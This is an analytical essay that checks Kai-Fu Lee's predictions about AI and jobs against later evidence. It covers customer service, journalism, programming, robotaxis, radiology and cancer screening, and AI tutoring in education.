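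The five-second rule should work best in customer service, and companies have automated a lot of it. In early 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna said its AI assistant was handling two-thirds of customer chats, the work of 700 full-time agents. A year later its chief executive admitted that quality had suffered and began hiring people again. Barclays' 10% fall in call-centre volumes is more typical of large, cautious companies, and it includes customers who solved their problem in an app without any AI. Companies automate the easy questions first, so the remaining agents deal with a higher proportion of angry customers and unusual cases.

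Lee's forecast for reporters was narrower than the lists suggest. He said in Beijing that AI could already write news, but only sports and quarterly results, and that it couldn't produce work like that of Hu Shuli, founder of the business magazine *Caixin*. Current models can draft a much wider range of articles, but they can't persuade a frightened official to talk, and an editor still has to decide whether a story is safe to publish.

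Newsrooms have lost many jobs because advertising moved to the internet. The Pew Research Center found that employment in American newspaper newsrooms fell by 57% between 2008 and 2020. Later losses can be attributed to AI only if they are shown to go beyond that decline.

### White-collar jobs first

In the CNBC interview of November 2017, Lee predicted that AI would take white-collar jobs before blue-collar ones. He said office work was "pure a quantitative analytical process" that software could do alone, while manual work often required hand-eye coordination that machines still lacked (quoted in Futurism). This view was unusual, and a US Senate report from 2025, which Cameron cites, still listed fast-food and warehouse workers among the most vulnerable. Lee wavered, since most of the examples he gave IEEE Spectrum in 2018 were manual jobs such as truck-driving, dishwashing and fruit picking.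 By 2024, according to Ma, he was again saying that white-collar jobs might disappear faster.

So far, the forecast in 人工智能 has been right about the order in which AI would reach different kinds of work. AI can now do a large share of the work done on office computers, and it has reached translators, call centres and programmers well before dishwashers. Job losses are still small compared with the number of office workers, so getting the order right is little evidence of how many people AI would replace.

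Lee's reason was only half right. The part about hand-eye coordination has held up much better than the part about quantitative work. Translating a contract or calming an angry customer is hardly a quantitative process. Those jobs became exposed to AI because language models learned to work with ordinary text, which Lee's 2017 account of AI mostly left out.

Lee also warned early, in 2021, that if AI fully automated entry-level work, companies would have no reason to hire and train young people. He said beginners might need "the pretense of working" while employers assessed them for promotion (Fortune (2021)). The fall in employment among young Americans in the occupations most exposed to AI fits his warning, but his remedy sounds expensive and rather bleak.

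### Office tasks that take a day

Programming is the hardest case for the five-second rule. AI agents, which carry out long series of steps on their own, now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. None of Lee's lists from 2016 and 2017 included programmers. At Columbia he told programmers to get ahead by using AI to check their code "or even to write new code". Barclays is now cutting developers, among other staff.

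If the rule covers programming because a day's programming consists of thousands of small choices that each take a few seconds, it covers nearly every job and can't be used to identify the safe ones. Deciding whether to close a factory also breaks down into small choices, such as which report to open and which figure to check.

The condition behind the rule has held up better than the rule itself. How easily someone can check an answer seems to matter much more than how long a person needs to think about it. A coding agent can test a program, see whether it passes and try again, and engineers can train the agent on millions of such attempts. Goldman Sachs' *What Will It Take for Companies to Capitalize on the Rise* (2025) reports that AI had so far dramatically changed only a few processes "with easily assessed outcomes", such as coding and customer service. The outcome of a small loan is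 also easy to assess.

Lee's belief that AI couldn't work across fields has fared worse. In the *New York Times* column, Lee wrote that AI did poorly at planning and "cross-domain" thinking. An agent that spends hours building a program has to plan, and if the program calculates sales tax, the agent also has to know some tax law.

The rule can also fail on quick decisions. A senior auditor who has read a clean set of accounts may need only a few seconds to decide to sign them. AI could do much of the checking beforehand, but the client is paying for a signature from someone a court can hold responsible, so some accountants will still be needed.

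## Driving, medicine and education

Lee's dates for driverless cars ranged from 2027, in his January 2017 article, to about 2032, in his Beijing speech that April. According to Xing, the book called "auto driving" a promising field but set no date. There are fewer dates for medicine and education, and it isn't clear that the book made any forecast about education.

### Driving

In the speech that Sinovation Ventures (2017) published, Lee expected cars to move from levels 1 and 2 of automation to levels 3 and 4, and then to full automation. SAE International, an engineers' association, first published these levels in 2014. In *对比了 11168 处修订,我们帮你划了「SAE 自动驾驶分级」更新版的全部重点*, Su (2021) calls them the industry's most common standard and notes that China's standard has a similar scale.

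| Level | What the car does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | warns the driver, or steps in briefly in an emergency | drives |
| 1 | steers or controls its speed | does the rest and supervises |
| 2 | steers and controls its speed | watches the road the whole time |
| 3 | drives itself in some conditions | takes over when the car asks |
| 4 | drives itself within a set area or set conditions | nothing, inside those limits |
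| 5 | drives itself wherever a person could | nothing |

For jobs, the big step is from level 3 to level 4. A taxi company with level 2 cars still has to pay someone to sit in each one, so it saves nothing on wages however good the software is. At level 4 it can remove the driver, but only inside the area where the system works. Progress through the lower levels is therefore weak evidence of when drivers will lose work.

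On the Beijing panel, Lee named three obstacles: the technology wasn't good enough, developers had too little data, and the cars cost too much (活动家). He thought developers would have to find ways for cars to learn in simulation. He also expected sensors to get cheaper and then be used in robots.

Lee's most direct forecast about driving jobs appeared in *Tech companies should stop pretending AI won’t destroy jobs* (MIT Technology Review, February 2018). An Uber driver taking him to a conference at MIT had asked how long his job would last. Lee said 15 to 20 years, and the driver was relieved because he would have retired by then. A driver in China, Lee wrote, would lose the job in about 10 years, "maybe 15 if he was lucky." Counted from the essay's publication, these ranges run from 2028 to 2033 in China and from 2033 to 2038 in the United States. Lee expected China to move faster on AI generally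 because it had more data, many young engineers and a government that pushed new technology. In the United States, by contrast, truckers were lobbying to stop tests of driverless trucks.

Caixin Global (2018) reported the American half of the forecast differently in its account of the same conference. There, Lee predicted that self-driving cars would be "a mass phenomenon" in 15 to 20 years. That is a much easier forecast to meet, because millions of people could be riding in driverless cars while most taxi drivers still have work.

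### Robotaxis in 2026

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, gives more than half a million rides a week, according to Sataua (2026) in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Most of them are in California. Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* calculated from the state regulator's data that Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week there in September, 50% more than a year earlier.

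Waymo also has a good safety record. It calculates that its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing injury over more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, than comparable human drivers would have had over the same distance. To get the human figure, the company starts from police crash records for the places where it operates, adds an estimate for unreported crashes, and gives more weight to the kinds of streets its cars use most.

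The comparison is reasonable, but Waymo chose the method and stands to benefit from a good result. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, found a smaller advantage. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, or 68% fewer (TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026)). The advantage may not hold everywhere, judging by the headline of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026). The crash rate also depends heavily on what counts as a crash. California's regulator counts any contact, however minor, and by that measure Waymo had 6.0 collisions per million miles in the third quarter.

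Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so miles driven by earlier versions are an uncertain guide to the current cars. Comparing Waymo with the average motorist is also a problem when the question is about jobs, because that average includes drunk drivers, 17-year-olds and people whose cars have bad brakes. A taxi company would want to compare the software with a sober professional in a new car, which is a higher standard.

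Even so, Lee's prediction at Columbia that AI would drive more safely than people by 2027 has very probably come true on the city streets where Waymo runs, but Waymo has had trouble on freeways. On 5 November 2026 three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Nobody was hurt. California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets, for the second time that year. Carscoops reported that by the end of the month Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet.

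Chinese companies run similar services. Baidu reported that Apollo Go, its robotaxi service, gave more than 250,000 fully driverless rides in its best week of October 2025. That November, Pony.ai had 961 robotaxis and WeRide had about 750. Pony.ai planned to have about 3,000 by the end of 2026, and it holds permits to charge for driverless rides in parts of Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen. Waymo had reached 250,000 weekly rides about six months before Apollo Go did, so China did not have the lead of five years or more that Lee expected.

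### Why there are still so many drivers

If a full-time driver completes about 80 trips a week, Waymo's half a million weekly rides would take about 6,000 drivers. Well over a million Americans drive for Uber or Lyft, many of them part-time. In China, local authorities had issued about 7.5 million ride-hailing licences by the end of 2024, up from roughly 3 million at the start of 2021. Not everyone with a licence drives, but the rise is too big to come only from unused licences. At 80 trips per driver, Apollo Go's best week in October 2025 would have taken about 3,000 drivers.

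Trucking has hardly changed. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 1.9 million heavy-truck drivers in 2016 and 2.2 million in 2024. China's transport ministry put the number of truck drivers in China at about 17 million in 2020. The American company Aurora began hauling freight without a driver in 2025, but only on one long route between depots in Dallas and Houston, where the weather is usually sunny.

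A level 4 service has to grow place by place. In each new area, the company has to map the roads, test there, get a permit and build somewhere to charge and clean the cars. A system that drives well in Phoenix is only partly prepared for a Boston winter. Leonard, Mindell and Stayton (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicles, Mobility, and Employment Policy*, expected a gradual spread, region by region. So far their forecast has been more accurate than Lee's from January 2017.

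Human drivers also have an economic advantage because they bring their own cars. Uber can have thousands of extra drivers on a Saturday night and pay nothing for them on Tuesday morning. A robotaxi company has to buy enough cars for Saturday and find a use for the extra ones on Tuesday. Hubbard reports that 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California in the third quarter had no rider aboard, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. Human drivers also cover many empty miles between fares, but Waymo's share of empty miles rose while its rides fell by 3%.

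The service still needs people. Waymo's remote staff helped stopped cars about four times per 100 rides, and Reimer pointed to "a lot of human components behind the scenes". This work takes far less labour than having a driver in each car, so it won't protect many driving jobs if the fleets become large.

Drivers may lose income well before their numbers fall. In 2024 Apollo Go had several hundred robotaxis in Wuhan and charged much less than taxis did. A taxi company there asked the city to restrict the robotaxis because its drivers were earning less. The complaint is weak evidence that robotaxis caused the drop, since many new ride-hailing drivers were also competing for the same passengers.

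Lee's ten-year forecast from January 2017 will fail for drivers. The 2028 date for China also looks far too early. The American dates are more plausible, at least as forecasts of when driverless cars will become common, and a city taxi driver who is 30 today has good reason to worry about them.

### Medicine

According to Xing, the book listed "computer-aided clinical diagnosis" among the most promising fields but again gave no date. On the Beijing panel, Lee said that AI would be reading tumours, CT scans and pathology slides within five years, or by 2022. He called this the most meaningful use of AI and thought it might even eliminate cancer. Besides the hospital firewalls, he saw patients' privacy as the main obstacle.

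Deep learning is well suited to scans. To a computer, a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) is a grid of numbers giving the brightness of each point. Engineers train a neural network on many thousands of old mammograms from women whose later biopsies or check-ups showed whether they had cancer. Its early layers learn to detect edges and specks, and its later layers respond to combinations of these that tend to mean cancer. The trained network gives each new image a score, and someone has to decide what score is high enough to call the woman back.

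That decision is harder than it looks, because cancer is rare among the women screened. If 6 out of 1,000 women have cancer, software that flags 90% of the cancers and wrongly flags 5% of the healthy women will flag about 5 women with cancer and 50 without. Sending all 55 for biopsies would be expensive and would put about 50 healthy women through a needless procedure. Either a doctor has to decide which women need a biopsy, or the software has to get much better at clearing healthy women.

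The best evidence on how this works in practice comes from a Swedish trial called MASAI, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is usual. In the other, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those with the top score, and one read the rest with the software's marks to help. In 2025 Veronica Hernström, Kristina Lång and colleagues reported that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the other, with almost the same rate of false alarms. The AI group also required 44% fewer readings by radiologists.

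Finding more cancers isn't always good, since some would never have caused harm. The researchers therefore also counted cancers that appeared between screenings, which are often dangerous ones that a reading missed. In results from January 2026, there were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. Because of the trial's design, these results can show that AI screening is no worse on this measure but can't establish that it is better, even though the rate was lower with AI.

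Much of the 44% saving comes from dropping the second reading, which is standard in much of Europe. American hospitals usually have only one radiologist read each mammogram, so they have no second reading to drop and less scope to cut radiologists' jobs.

China's regulator approved its first deep learning medical device in January 2020, so Lee's five-year forecast for getting AI into use was about right. More recently, Alibaba's research arm trained a model to detect pancreatic cancer on CT scans taken without injected dye, where it is very hard to see and radiologists don't normally look for it. A hospital in Ningbo began running the model on scans that patients were having for other reasons. The *New York Times* reported in January 2026 that it had checked more than 180,000 scans since late 2024 and helped doctors find about two dozen pancreatic cancers, 14 of them early. Nobody had been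 doing these checks before, so the software gave doctors more patients to follow up.

Hospitals have less reason to buy software that only speeds up existing work. Under national pricing guidance from late 2024, Chinese hospitals can't charge patients extra for using AI to help read a scan. They have to recover the software's cost by saving staff time, which works only if they then hire fewer people or do more scans.

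### What happened to radiologists

Lee's forecast for radiologists was harsher than the one for doctors in general. In his 2018 essay he put doctors among the few professions where a person and AI together would do better than either alone. A year later, radiologists were tenth on a list of the first ten occupations that AI would replace, published in China Daily's *Will an AI take YOUR job in 2019?* (2019). Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, had made a similar forecast in 2016, when he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten.

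In 2025 American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology, and vacancies were also at record levels. Radiologists earned about $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015. The Royal College of Radiologists estimated in its 2024 census that Britain had 29% fewer radiologists than it needed. Doctors order more scans each year, partly because scans have become quicker and cheaper. Radiologists also spend much of their day on work other than reading scans, such as advising surgeons and deciding which scan a patient should have.

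Lee's forecast about radiologists is one of his clearest misses so far, though he was right about the technology. Hospitals might have hired even more radiologists without AI, so a shortage doesn't rule out an effect on jobs.

In his later book, which Carmine Gallo quotes, Lee had "little doubt" that AI would eventually "far surpass" doctors at diagnosis, though he still expected doctors and AI to work together. This partnership may be less productive than he hoped. In 2024 Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 American doctors difficult written cases and let a randomly chosen half use the language model GPT-4. Those with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference too small to mean much. The model alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, so most of the doctors who had it evidently didn't know when to rely on it.

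Doctors may also lose skills they stop practising. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to spot polyps. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22% afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so the two groups of patients may have differed. If the effect is real, it undermines Lee's hope that doctors will keep catching cases the machine misses.

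### Education

The book gives advice on what to learn, but Xing's account of it contains no forecast about AI in teaching. In extracts from the education chapter, which circulated widely in the Chinese press, Lee and Wang described skills that people can master by memory and repetition as the least valuable in an age of AI. They recommended judgment about complex systems, taste, creative thinking and the ability to deal with other people. They also told readers to learn by doing, to learn from machines and to follow their interests.

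Lee described his ideas about classrooms in an interview with the American education site EdSurge, which 创新工场 published in Chinese. He said classrooms had barely changed in thousands of years, with one teacher talking and the pupils listening. He wanted the best teacher in each subject, perhaps a Nobel laureate for physics, to teach 1,000 pupils at once through interactive video, with an assistant in each room to answer questions. AI could monitor pupils' faces to detect who was lost or asleep, and an app could then help those pupils catch up.

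The plan would change teachers' jobs more than it would remove them. A thousand pupils in classes of 40 need 25 classroom teachers, and under the plan they would need 25 assistants and one star teacher. The assistants might earn less, and some would surely resent it. Lee said Sinovation was investing in this kind of teaching in China and had put money into about 50 education companies, so he was describing products he hoped to sell.

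Trials of AI tutors have had good results when the designers stopped the tutor from giving away the answers. At Harvard, Gregory Kestin and colleagues (2025) had 194 physics students learn one topic in class and another at home with an AI tutor. The students learned about twice as much with the tutor, in less time. The trial covered two topics in one well-designed course with very able students.

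Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who could use a standard GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better on practice problems in mathematics than those who had only their notes, but 17% worse than them in an exam without the chatbot. A version that gave hints instead of answers avoided most of the harm, but its users did no better in the exam than students who had never had AI. The effect on learning depends on the chatbot's design, and the design pupils like best is probably the worst, so Lee's confidence that AI would help pupils understand more was only half justified.

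Government policy has threatened teachers' jobs in China more than AI has. In July 2021 the government banned for-profit tutoring of schoolchildren in core subjects. New Oriental, one of the largest tutoring firms, dismissed about 60,000 people that year. VIPKid, which Sinovation had backed, had to stop selling lessons with teachers abroad to Chinese children. Falling births now threaten teaching jobs too, and the number of kindergarten teachers in China fell by more than 200,000 in 2024.

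Since autumn 2025 Beijing has required its schools to give at least eight hours of AI lessons a year, and China's education ministry wants AI education in nearly all schools by 2030. The ministry's 2025 guidelines also bar primary pupils from using open-ended text generators on their own and teachers from handing their teaching over to AI. Under rules like these, even a very good AI tutor would be slow to replace a Chinese schoolteacher.

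### Lee's advice on what to learn

Lee changed his mind about teachers. At Columbia in May 2017 he expected AI to replace many of them, but in January 2019 they were on his list of ten safe occupations (China Daily). He still held this view in August 2026, when he named teachers, nurses and tour guides as people who do "care-centered work" (Beijing Daily).

His advice to parents has changed more than he tends to admit. In the EdSurge interview he suggested that children good at mathematics and physics should consider computer science and AI, because the people who write and control AI would be at the top of the food chain. The 2019 list of safe jobs also included computer scientists, engineers and fiction writers. By August 2026 he was recommending fields with little data, open-ended work, physical jobs and human relationships, with plumbing and air-conditioner repair among his examples.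 The new advice is sensible given how good AI has become at programming and how clumsy robots still are. But someone who chose programming at 15 because of the 2019 list would now be about 22, and might well be looking for a first job in a poor market.

Other parts have held up better. Ma (2024) reports in *李开复早年预测:到2027年人工智能将取代一半人类工作* that in March 2024 Lee told parents to stop worrying about children using ChatGPT to cheat, since employers would judge the finished work. That is good advice for a 25-year-old, but the Turkish trial suggests that parents have reason to worry about a pupil who hasn't yet learned algebra.

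Lee's most consistent advice is to learn to get on with people. In 2019 he urged parents to teach children why helping others matters, and in 2024 he called earning trust the most important skill. He thought AI could fake the qualities that earn trust, but people would not accept the fake for at least 50 years. That estimate already looks too long. In a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, 72% of teenagers had tried an AI companion, and about a third of those who used one found talking to it at least as satisfying as talking to friends. Half of the users said they didn't trust what it told them.
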